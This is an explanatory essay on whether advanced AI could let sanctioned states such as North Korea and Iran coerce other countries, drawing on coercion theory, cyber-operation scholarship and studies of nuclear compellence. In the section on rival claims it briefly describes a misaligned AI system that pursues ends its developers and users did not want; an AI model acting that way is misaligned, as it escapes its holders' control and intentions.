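# Advanced AI as a tool of state coercion, and whether the danger lies in the technology or in who controls it

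## What is meant by coercion, advanced AI and the wrong hands

Many people worry that a hostile and isolated government could use artificial intelligence to force its will on other countries. In the simplest version of this fear, a state under heavy sanctions, usually North Korea or Iran, gets a very powerful AI system that could shut down power grids, empty banks or design new weapons. It then threatens other countries with damage unless they lift the sanctions, recognise the regime and pull back their troops.

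How well founded this fear is depends partly on what its terms mean. "Coercion" is much narrower than "hostile act". "Advanced AI" may mean a product on sale today or a machine that nobody has built. "The wrong hands" implies that the danger comes from the holder rather than the technology, which is disputed.

### Coercion and other hostile acts

Coercion means threatening harm to make another party act, or refrain from acting, against its own preference. The coercer may do some damage to show what more could follow, but the aim is to make the target comply. An army that shells an island's harbour and promises to stop once the garrison leaves is using coercion, whereas an army that storms the island is using brute force.

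Compellence is coercion meant to make a target do something or stop doing something, while deterrence is coercion meant to keep a target from acting. On 1 December 2026, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's parliamentary speaker and chief negotiator, warned that if the United States kept up its naval blockade of Iranian ports, no other country would export oil through the Persian Gulf either, as IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reported. This was compellence because it demanded an end to the blockade and threatened a harm that the United States could avoid by complying, and it required no AI. UNN's *Kim Jong Un ordered the expansion of North Korea’s nuclear program* reports an example of deterrence from November, when the North Korean leader said that any attempt to question his country's nuclear status would be an "open declaration of war". He was asking other states only to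 leave things as they are. Scholars generally consider compellence harder to achieve than deterrence, and compellence is mostly what people fear from a North Korea or an Iran with powerful AI.

States that are not isolated also use coercion. The American blockade, for example, is an attempt to put pressure on Iran's government until it changes course. A US Treasury official told the Washington Post that time was running out for Tehran to return to the negotiating table, according to *ترامب*, a 3 December report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Analysts who spoke to the Post warned that economic distress might instead push Iran into harsher retaliation. Donald Trump also made the demand less clear by saying that same week that he was no longer looking for an agreement, and a government that cannot tell what would end the pressure has little reason to yield.

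Most of the hostile acts that governments and security companies attribute to North Korea and Iran contain no demand on another government, blurred or otherwise:

- **Theft.** In October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor, as CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* recounts. The thieves wanted the money and needed nobody's consent.
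- **Espionage.** North Koreans take remote technology jobs under false identities, and some of them have permission from their superiors to steal their employers' intellectual property, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*. A spy hopes that the target never notices. A threat is useless unless the target hears it.
- **Sabotage.** In May 2026 an Iranian-backed group with the name Cyber Isnaad Front programmed an Israeli industrial refrigeration system to fail. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes the attack and notes that there is no direct evidence of AI in it. Sabotage turns into coercion only when the attacker offers to stop in exchange for something.
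- **Repression at home.** Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, also judges that AI surveillance systems which Iran deployed during and after the protests of 2022 probably helped the regime to crush unrest in January 2026. Threats are involved here, but they fall on the state's own population and ask nothing of other countries.

Theft and coercion are not entirely separate. 38 North mentions that theft from an employer sometimes leads to extortion, which has the same form as coercion, although a company can pay without any government changing its policy. Theft can also finance later threats, and US officials have repeatedly accused North Korea of funding its weapons programme through cybercrime. Still, the number of North Korean hacks is a poor measure of how often North Korea has successfully coerced anyone.

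### Advanced AI, and what it means to have it

Advanced AI means systems at or near the best available in a given year. A model that led the field two years ago may therefore no longer count as advanced, though a copy of it on someone's server is as capable as it was then.

Some authors instead use "advanced AI" to mean hypothetical systems that would surpass human experts in nearly every field, often called "superintelligence". The distinction matters because arguments about one kind of system do not carry over to the other. If a superintelligence could locate every submarine in a rival navy, it would not follow that a chatbot hackers can rent today could do so. Likewise, a modest record of misuse so far is weak evidence about systems that do not yet exist.

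A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can record or refuse those requests or shut the user's account. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model without the developer seeing the use. This makes open-weight models attractive to a sanctioned state. Goldman (2026), in *Iran has the intent—and increasingly the tools—for AI-powered cyberattacks*, quotes Leeron Walter of the data-protection company Teramind, who expects Iran to prefer locally run models with "no kill switch, no logging, and no terms of service".

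Running a model takes compute, or processing power, which in practice comes mostly from specialised chips. Training one of the best models takes far more. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability, is cheaper. So when someone says that Iran might "get" advanced AI, they could mean opening an account under a false name, downloading weights, stealing them, distilling a foreign model or training a new one from nothing. These differ enormously in cost and in how easily someone else can stop them, since a company can close an account overnight but can't recall weights that have been downloaded.

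Access control is any measure that determines who may obtain or use a capability, from account bans to export rules for chips. Such measures must account for dual use, which means that the same capability can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for an engineer to repair can also find it for someone who wants to break in.

### North Korea and Iran

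North Korea is one of nine nuclear-armed states, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but estimates of its arsenal differ by a factor of two. In August 2026 Trump gave the number of weapons as 57. The next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament it was around 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). He later explained that he had taken the figure from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists estimates about 60. The country has been under UN sanctions since 2006, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. Its TraderTraitor hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency over the last decade, according to Greig's *Feds announce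 seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). But the country lacks advanced chips, is short of data and electricity, and cannot develop leading AI models, according to Kim Sang-bae's *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*. It reportedly uses older server processors and consumer graphics cards for jobs such as analysing reconnaissance images and steering drones, and draws on Russian battlefield experience, Chinese research and openly available software. According to 38 North, its military intelligence service also appears to be setting up AI research units, including one named Research Center 227, near the universities that train its hackers.

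Iran is not on SIPRI's list. The United States and Israel struck its nuclear sites in 2025, and by April 2026 Tehran had still not let UN inspectors back in (Gulf News, *US-Iran ceasefire*). In July Ghalibaf again denied that they would see the bombed sites (Mint, *US-Iran war news LIVE*), so outsiders have little first-hand knowledge of what survives there. On 28 February 2026 the same two countries began the air campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and a memorandum in June extended it for at least 60 days (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran war LIVE updates*, 2026). The deal collapsed in mid-July, when Trump reimposed the naval blockade (ABC News, *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran*, 2026). Washington then restricted air and land transport as well (The Straits Times, *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter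 US blockade*). A campaign of economic isolation that began in August has put sanctions on more than 280 targets, according to US Treasury figures cited by Al Bayan. Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within two days if the United States meets its conditions first; shipping there in the week to 18 November was about 65% below its pre-war level (Fakti.bg, *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table*). The experts Goldman interviewed in March rank Iran among the most capable cyber powers after the United States, China and Russia. Khamenei ordered a national AI strategy in 2021, but Recorded Future finds that sanctions and isolation have severely limited it.

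North Korea can already threaten other countries with its warheads, and Iran can threaten them through the Strait of Hormuz, on which much of the world's oil trade depends. The important question in both cases is how much AI would add to that power.

### The rival claims

On the "wrong hands" framing, AI is dangerous mainly because certain actors might get control of it. The concern is misuse, meaning harm that a person or state intentionally uses AI to cause. If this is right, the sensible policy is to deny those actors access. Governments would restrict chip exports, companies would guard their model weights and vet their customers, and developers would think hard before releasing open models. Trustworthy states would keep building AI, perhaps faster, to stay ahead.

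The rival claim is that the danger lies in the technology, whoever holds it. Even a government with a good reputation might give in to the temptation to coerce once it had an overwhelming advantage, or might lose control of a copy of the system. The system might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers and users did not want, and its holder's good intentions would not prevent that. On this view, keeping AI from Pyongyang would leave most of the problem in place, and building it first would not solve the problem either. Limits would have to bind everyone, including the states and companies that now propose to guard the technology, through compulsory testing, ceilings on what anyone may build, or a treaty.

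Harm might also come from competition between states without any single holder of AI intending it, a possibility that fits neither claim well. Kim Sang-bae describes how this could happen in Korea. Planners in Seoul had assumed that the South's lead in AI would help to deter the North from using nuclear weapons. But if the North came to believe that this lead threatened the survival of its arsenal, it might strike first, with AI-assisted attacks or even nuclear weapons, even though the South wanted only to be safe. Kim offers this as a possibility in a newspaper column and cites no case in which it has happened. If he is right about the mechanism, the natural remedies are arrangements between governments, such as crisis hotlines or agreed limits on using AI to hunt for nuclear weapons. Kim instead calls for closer security cooperation among South Korea, the United States and Japan.

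Asking what would remove a particular danger helps to identify its source. If the danger would end once a different government owned the same system, the problem is the owner. If it would remain whoever owned the system, the problem is the technology. If it would persist among well-meaning owners for as long as they feared one another, the problem is their rivalry. The answer may differ for a bank robbery, an engineered disease and a nuclear crisis.

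### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can establish whether the steps from AI to a believable threat are logically consistent, but not whether any government has taken them. The record of nuclear and cyber threats is better evidence of what happens in practice, since it includes real targets that gave in or held out. But that record is short, and it contains little clear evidence of successful deterrence, because when nobody attacks, historians have to guess whether the threat was the reason.

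Much of the evidence on how states use AI now comes from provider threat reports, in which AI and security companies describe misuse they have detected. An AI company sees only its own users, so its reports give a minimum for total misuse and would not include, for example, a downloaded model running in Tehran. In such cases, investigators rely on traces of AI use in what they find. Recorded Future reports that the security company Group-IB concluded from emojis in a program's debugging messages that Iranian hackers had used AI to write part of it, since human programmers rarely put emojis there.

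Controlled tests measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than without it. Unlike most incident reports, these tests can isolate the AI's contribution, but volunteers with a few hours and a set task are a poor stand-in for an intelligence service with a budget and years to work. Figures on chips, prices and open models show what a state could obtain, but not whether it has obtained it or could use it. The effectiveness of access controls may be the hardest to judge, because officials can count the accounts they closed and the chips they seized, but not the ones they missed.

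## How advanced AI could give a state coercive power, in theory

A government can be capable of terrible damage and still gain nothing by threatening it. The usual explanation goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who treats the power to hurt as bargaining power in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argues that hurting people gains nothing in itself, so unless the motive is sport or revenge, the purpose must be to influence somebody's behavior. That works only if the victim expects the violence and can avoid it by giving way.

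A coercer must be able to hurt the target, which includes knowing what the target values. It must make a clear demand, so that the target understands which behaviour brings the harm and which averts it. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the target believes harm will follow a refusal. The condition people most often forget is assurance, meaning that the target believes compliance will bring relief. A guard who shouts "one more step and I shoot" is also implicitly promising not to shoot someone who stops. If the intruder expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop.

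### A simple model of a threat

One inequality captures most of this. Let C be what it would cost the target to concede, and H the harm that the coercer threatens. Let p be the chance that the target suffers the harm after refusing, and q the chance that it suffers the harm despite complying. Refusal then costs the target pH on average, and compliance costs C + qH. Compliance is the cheaper option if C + qH < pH, which rearranges to:

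C < (p − q)H

The most a target would give up is the threatened harm multiplied by how much compliance reduces the chance of suffering it. In a hypothetical case, a state threatens to do $10 billion of damage to a neighbour's power grid. The neighbour puts the chance of harm at 0.3 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies, so it would concede anything worth up to $2 billion.

| Case | H | p | q | Largest concession |
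|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | $10bn | 0.3 | 0.1 | $2bn |
| AI triples the harm | $30bn | 0.3 | 0.1 | $6bn |
| The target's AI defences then halve p | $30bn | 0.15 | 0.1 | $1.5bn |
| Nobody trusts the threatener | $30bn | 0.3 | 0.3 | nothing |

The defences leave the attacker worse off than before either side had AI. This assumes that q stays at 0.1, perhaps because the remaining risk comes from malware already inside the network. If the defences stopped half of all attacks, including those that would follow compliance, q would fall to 0.05 and the limit would be $3 billion. The attacker would then still gain from AI, but much less than it hoped.

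When victims expect a government to attack them whether or not they comply, q equals p and the limit is zero however large H becomes, so a bigger weapon doesn't help the government.

The chance p is the chance that the coercer carries out its threat multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. For example, p is 0.3 if an attack has a 50% chance of being launched and would succeed 60% of the time. AI may make an attack more likely to work without making the coercer more willing to launch it. Fear of retaliation mostly affects that willingness.

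Governments do not price lives and sovereignty in dollars like this, and a cabinet might give up far more than the formula suggests to escape a small chance of catastrophe. All the numbers are the target's beliefs, so a threat can work without a real capability behind it or fail despite one. C is hard to estimate because a concession can invite further demands. If giving up $1 billion today would bring three more demands of the same size, and the target expects to meet them, the true cost is $4 billion. Research by the political scientist Todd Sechser suggests that weak states sometimes defy strong ones to discourage such demands by gaining a reputation for toughness.

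### Why more power can weaken a threat

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that extra power both helps and hinders a state's attempts at coercion. A state that is more likely to win a fight is more willing to start one, which makes its threats more believable. The same advantage makes it more likely to make another demand after the target has complied, so the target has less reason to believe its promises.

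In the inequality, more power raises both p and q. Suppose AI strengthens the coercer in the original example, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6, but the target now thinks there is a 0.5 chance of suffering even if it gives in. The largest concession it would make falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If q had risen little enough, the concession would have grown. Cebul and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about the net effect of power. They expect a state to benefit from a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not pressing its advantage.

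They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about a hypothetical confrontation with China. They randomly varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurance less so, as the theory predicts, and a record of restraint made the assurance more credible. The respondents were members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that political elites tend to think more strategically. But the experiment isolates the effect of power on trust, which is rarely possible with historical cases.

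This kind of mistrust extends beyond pariah states. Muammar al-Gadhafi asked for and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme under a 2003 deal, but the United States intervened militarily against him in 2011. Any government weighing an American promise of restraint can now take that into account, and North Korea or Iran would have to overcome similar doubts about its own promises.

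This problem is less severe for deterrence. A state that warns its neighbour not to invade is already leaving that neighbour alone, which makes its promise to keep doing so more believable. The neighbour also gives up little by not invading, so C may be close to zero. An AI capability too weak to compel anyone to lift sanctions might therefore still help deter an attack.

### What AI would change, channel by channel

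When people imagine AI giving a state coercive power, they usually think of cyberattacks. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software and helps an intruder exploit them would make an attack on a power grid or a bank more likely to succeed. It might also increase the damage by letting a small team attack many targets at once. But a blackout usually ends, and what governments want from one another is often worth more than the damage. In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) concede that the United States would not surrender Hawaii to avoid a power cut, but they expect cyber threats to win concessions on lesser interests.

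Cyberattacks are also difficult to control. War on the Rocks summarises the arguments of sceptics of cyber coercion, who point out that the effects are hard to predict, so an attacker may not do the intended damage to the intended target at the right time. Malware could also keep spreading after the victim has given in. AI would ease this problem if it made attacks more precise, but could worsen it by making them faster and more autonomous.

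With biological weapons, AI would mainly affect H, which could become enormous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes novel weapons of mass destruction among the things that some people expect very advanced AI to make possible. But a contagious disease is poorly suited to coercion. It could spread to the coercer's own people or allies, which makes the threat harder to believe. And because no one can call off an outbreak once it has begun, the coercer can offer relief only before an attack. Such a weapon might be more useful to a state as a last resort against invasion, when it has little left to lose.

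Missiles and drones already give states the ability to hurt their enemies, and AI would mostly make these weapons more likely to get through defences. It could help them find targets, keep flying when an enemy jams their signals, or attack in such large, coordinated numbers that air defences run short of interceptors. These weapons have a large advantage over cyber tools because a state can show what they can do, as in a missile test, without stopping them from working later. But defenders can also use AI to track incoming weapons or find the launchers.

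For North Korea, the extra harm that AI would let it threaten may matter less than it first appears. Its nuclear warheads already let it threaten very great harm, yet the sanctions remain, so other governments are not refusing to give way because it lacks the means to hurt them. To change their decision, AI would have to change their beliefs about whether North Korea would attack if they refused, or hold back if they complied.

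Mass persuasion affects C, which is how much the target loses by giving in. Tailored messages could convince voters that a concession would do them little harm, or that the threatened war is certain unless their government yields. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a country could gain a decisive advantage through "super-persuasion" rather than through cyberattack, physical force or economic power. Persuasion that effective would not really be coercion, because people who want the outcome don't need to be threatened. More ordinary propaganda could support a threat but could also backfire. If the public discovers that a foreign government has been manipulating it, giving in becomes more humiliating and C goes up.

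Better strategic advice could improve every part of the threat a little. Schelling stresses that a coercer must know what its adversary treasures and fears. An AI adviser might estimate how much the target would concede, so that the coercer can demand slightly less than that, and suggest wording that makes clear what would end the pressure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of leading models in simulated nuclear crises, reports that they showed "sophisticated reasoning". But the target can consult an AI adviser too. Good advice also does not help a leader who cannot bring himself to follow it. Even if an adviser recommends restraint, the target still has to believe that the leader will show it.

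A lasting lead in AI itself could change all of the terms at once, because the leader could keep producing new weapons, defences and plans before anyone else caught up. The leader's coercive power would depend on how far behind the others were.

### The secrecy problem

A state can parade a missile and still use it later, but proving that it has a cyber weapon may make the weapon useless. Neuman and Poznansky give the example of a state that threatens to attack the floodgates of a particular dam. The dam's operators then know where to look, so they repair the weakness or take the controls off the internet, and the state can no longer carry out its threat. If the state gives no details, its victim has little reason to believe the threat.

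This is one reason many scholars doubt that cyber threats coerce well. Borghard and Lonergan, in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), largely concluded that cyber operations fit the classic conditions for coercion badly, according to Vićić, Davis and Mehta in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (2025). They also hold that cyber coercion needs attribution, since a victim cannot satisfy a demand without knowing what the attack was for. Borghard and Lonergan's later article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, adds that a government may not have a suitable cyber capability when it wants to retaliate, and that the effects are uncertain even if it does.

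Neuman and Poznansky propose a way around the problem. The coercer privately tells the target about one zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the defenders, and attaches its demand. The target can repair that flaw, but it now has reason to think that the coercer holds others at least as damaging. Giving up a valuable flaw also shows the coercer's determination, and the choice of flaw indicates how much the issue matters to it. For example, revealing a route into a city's water supply is a stronger signal than revealing a route into a database. Because the exchange is private, the target can yield without public embarrassment.

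They were writing in 2016 and do not discuss AI, but AI might help, because a state loses little by giving weaknesses away if it can replace them quickly. Suppose that a state finds 10 usable weaknesses a month, and that defenders independently discover and repair a fifth of its stock each month. The stock settles at 50, where the state gains 10 and loses 10 each month. If AI triples the state's rate of discovery, the stock settles at 150. If the defenders' AI then raises the repair rate from a fifth to three fifths, the stock returns to 50. The size of the stock therefore depends on how fast the state finds weaknesses relative to how fast defenders repair them, and a hospital running 20-year-old equipment may not be able to repair anything quickly, even when it knows what is wrong.

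Giving away a zero-day is impressive partly because finding it took months of skilled work. If an AI system can find another within hours, however, the gesture still proves the coercer's ability but is weak evidence of its determination. The original risks also remain. Several weapons may depend on the same flaw, so that revealing it disarms more of the arsenal than the coercer intended. The target may also misread the message, or even take it for goodwill.

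Another reply to the secrecy problem is that a coercer need not announce anything. It could cause harm for months, and deny it, until the target tires. Vićić and colleagues discuss a model by Joseph in which nobody claims the attacks, but the victim gradually notices that trouble always follows certain policies and changes those policies. Their own model instead deals with sabotage that the victim never notices. The example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Engineers there might have expected up to 10% of their centrifuges to fail in ordinary use. Perhaps more than 20% failed, while the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong, and Iranian officials began to doubt their own scientists.

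Hidden sabotage of this kind lowers C. Suppose a weapons programme would be worth $10 billion to a government if it succeeded. If the government expects a 50% chance of success, giving up the programme costs it $5 billion. If mysterious failures convince it that the chance is only 15%, giving up costs $1.5 billion, and a threat that could extract $2 billion is now enough to make it do so. The effect fades once the target suspects sabotage, because it stops blaming its engineers. In the extreme case, the saboteur gains nothing but has to continue, since stopping would encourage the target further.

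The method also needs open pressure, so that a state gains some relief by abandoning its programme. Sanctions put that pressure on Iran. North Korea has no comparable economic leverage over its rivals, although Iran has some through the Strait of Hormuz.

Deniability may not protect a coercer for long. In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) argues that anyone who uses harm to change a policy has to reveal which policy, and this exposes an interest that the victim can retaliate against. If anonymous attacks on banks stopped whenever a country relaxed its sanctions on Pyongyang, investigators would not need to trace the computers to suspect North Korea. Blagden would retaliate against the interest even without knowing exactly who was responsible, though he admits this could hurt innocent parties.

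Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Russia used disruptive cyber operations and propaganda against Ukraine for nearly a decade to wear down its political will. The campaign failed, and Russia invaded in 2022. It predated today's AI, so its failure doesn't rule out that a faster and cheaper campaign would succeed. But Ukraine was poorer than most of the countries that North Korea or Iran would want to coerce, and it faced a stronger attacker.

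### Monopoly and parity

The most dramatic claims about AI and coercion concern a state that alone holds a decisive capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with very powerful AI might reassure others, defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper treats it as deeply uncertain whether this is technically possible. Those who believe it is possible often imagine AI-enabled cyberwarfare that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, including its nuclear forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes this view and quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be enough to gain such an advantage.

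Disabling a target's ability to retaliate would remove the main reason for not carrying out a threat against it. p could then approach 1 while H is very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue rivals in lesser conflicts but nuclear deterrence still holds. Under subnuclear dominance, a nuclear-armed target can still answer an intolerable demand by threatening nuclear retaliation.

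The assurance problem would be worst for a state with a monopoly on advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes the fear of "trampling", in which a state with such an advantage uses it to undermine another country's survival. A government that expects trampling whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying, since q is as high as p, and it may prefer to fight while it can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that countries afraid of being left behind might turn to sabotage or even ballistic missile strikes. Pursuing a monopoly could thus provoke a war before the monopoly was complete. An isolated state would be especially exposed, since its enemies might attack before they knew what it had built. Iran, for example, had no known nuclear weapon when strikes hit its nuclear sites in 2025.

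A monopolist strong enough to survive all this might take what it wanted without making threats. But it would still need coercion for some purposes because, as Schelling points out, brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. An army can seize a port, for example, but it needs people to cooperate in running it.

A state that trails richer rivals, as North Korea and Iran do, is in a quite different position. Military strength is relative, so its army may be useless against a stronger one, but Schelling notes that one side's power to hurt does not cancel the other's, which works in the weaker state's favour. North Korea could cause Americans pain without having better AI than the United States, provided its AI was good enough to get past the defences Americans had installed, which may be well behind the best that their laboratories could offer.

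The trailing state cannot control how its rivals defend themselves or respond. They can use better models and more compute to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attack. They can also retaliate, with or without AI. Unlike Iran, North Korea has nuclear warheads, which give it some protection against the harshest responses. That protection may make its smaller threats more believable.

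The coercive power a state gains from advanced AI also depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. *Against racing to AGI* considers it plausible that a very advanced system would give a decisive advantage over competitors using current AI, but not over competitors only slightly behind. If that is right, a state that copied the leader's model would move closer to parity without gaining the leader's advantage, because its threats would face defenders with the same model. The copy could be far more dangerous to a country with no comparable system than to the country it came from.

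### What the "coerce the world" scenario assumes

For one isolated state with a powerful AI system to coerce the rest of the world, several things must be true together:

- AI gives the state a way to do harm that its existing weapons do not, or makes an old threat much more believable.
- Defenders with more money, chips and engineers fail to close the gap, and go on failing for as long as the demand stands.
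- The state can prove what it has without enabling its targets to neutralise it.
- Its leaders would carry out the threat despite the retaliation, and other governments believe this.
- Those governments also believe that the attacks would stop if they complied, and that no larger demand would follow.
- Enough of them give way at about the same time.

The last assumption gets little attention. Lifting sanctions, for example, requires decisions in several capitals, and if one large country refuses, most of the pressure can remain. Threatening all of them at once also gives them a common enemy and a reason to share information, so the others can learn from an attack on one country what they need to repair. A coercing state would do better to threaten only the most vulnerable country and demand something it could grant alone.

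Most of these requirements are easier to meet when the demand is smaller. A company whose computers have stopped working may pay a ransom whether or not the attacker could coerce the world. Assurance is also unusually strong in ransomware cases, because the criminals depend on a reputation for restoring files. A small government might quietly drop a criminal case or release some frozen money. Such concessions have a low C, so even a modest H and a doubtful promise could be enough to secure them.

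## What past nuclear and cyber threats show

If the ability to do more harm were enough to win concessions, nuclear-armed states would get their way more often than other states. Political scientists have tried to measure whether they do, and they disagree. Cyber operations provide a second record, since they do far less damage than nuclear weapons but states use them constantly.

### Do nuclear states win more of their demands?

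In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 compellent threats of military force between 1918 and 2001. Because states sometimes made threats jointly, there were 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force.

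| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

Nuclear states might have done badly for unrelated reasons, so the researchers adjusted for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and shows of force. The predicted success rate was then 41% for a challenger without nuclear weapons and 29% for one with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the safest reading is that the weapons didn't help, not that they did harm. The conclusion was the same under looser definitions of success that allowed partial compliance or fighting that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

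Sechser and Fuhrmann blame a lack of credibility. A nuclear weapon can't free a hostage or reopen a canal, and using one to win a territorial dispute could destroy the territory. Using one would also provoke an international backlash out of proportion to what most challengers want, since their survival is rarely at stake. In 1968, for example, North Korea seized the American spy ship USS Pueblo. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and North Korea had none, yet American threats did not free the crew. They came home after 11 months, when Washington signed an apology while disowning it.

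The dataset does contain ten successes by nuclear challengers, from seven crises. Only two, over Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack. When the United States made Haiti's military rulers restore the elected president in 1994, nobody expected it to use nuclear weapons.

### Why Kroenig reaches a different answer

Sechser and Fuhrmann first published this argument in a 2013 article on nuclear blackmail. The same issue of the journal carried a study by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig that seemed to show the opposite. Kroenig looked at 52 pairs of states from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail. He called the finding "strong and unambiguous" on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

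Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested whether a larger arsenal helps and found that it didn't, which contradicts Kroenig. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as a case and what they count as a win.

Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85% of the crises in it contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue civilians from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other. It also doesn't separate successful threats from successful wars. Many studies therefore treat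 the 1991 Gulf War as a win for the United States, even though Iraq had rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait. Kroenig replies that every dataset has limitations and that scholars have long relied on this one.

Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-analysed Kroenig's study and called its finding "extremely unrobust", because reasonable changes to the coding or the statistical model made it disappear. The study covers only 20 crises, so reclassifying one or two can matter a great deal. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley also questions how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which state is the "challenger". In his example, Cuba, the United States demanded that the Soviet missiles leave, but one could also say that the Soviet Union made the challenge by sending them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the literature is inconclusive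 because nuclear crises do not all work the same way, so the answer depends on which ones a researcher includes.

Downes and Glaser (2024) point out in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides' statistics test whether possessing nuclear weapons improves a state's results, including in disputes where the weapons were irrelevant, and not whether nuclear threats work. They looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened nuclear use if it didn't get one. They found only ten such threats since 1945 and judged about 30% of them successful: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban crisis (in which both sides gained something), and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Reclassifying a single threat would move the success rate by ten percentage points.

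On balance, Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better evidence on compellence, because their cases contain actual demands. Their conclusion does not extend to deterrence, and they accept that nuclear weapons can deter well. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse advocates of nuclear superiority of blurring this distinction and expecting weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe to also extract political concessions.

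### How choosing one's threats distorts the numbers

Success rates can hide bargaining power because a stronger state may demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example of 500 crises in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and 500 in which weak states demand 30%. Both groups succeed half the time, but if a refused demand gains nothing, the strong states get 45% of the disputed goods on average and the weak states get 15%.

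Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states made harder demands. About 51% of the nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other challengers, so on this measure the nuclear states asked for less. But the measure is crude, since a demand for one border post and a demand for a whole province both count as territorial. States with dangerous neighbours or large ambitions are also more likely to build nuclear weapons, and their disputes might have gone badly whether or not they had them.

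A target government that expects to give in under nuclear pressure can avoid the dispute or settle it early, so the governments still resisting when a nuclear threat arrives tend to be the most determined. Downes and Glaser argue that, as a result, the outcome of most nuclear crises cannot be predicted from the size of the arsenals. They make an exception for threats that come as a surprise, where they expect a large advantage in destructive power to help. Japan's leaders, for example, could not have allowed for the atomic bomb when they went to war, because they did not know that it would exist. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the later version of their paper published in Security Studies, keeps the same distinction.

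### What nuclear weapons have bought North Korea

North Korea's nuclear weapons have probably made an attack on it less likely, but they strengthened a deterrent that was already working. Safety is the benefit most often credited to the arsenal. No country has attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test in October 2006, while the United States has bombed both Libya and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. But nobody invaded North Korea in the 53 years between the Korean War armistice and that test. It had artillery within range of Seoul and a defence treaty with China. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon and held back, partly because it feared a war on the peninsula.

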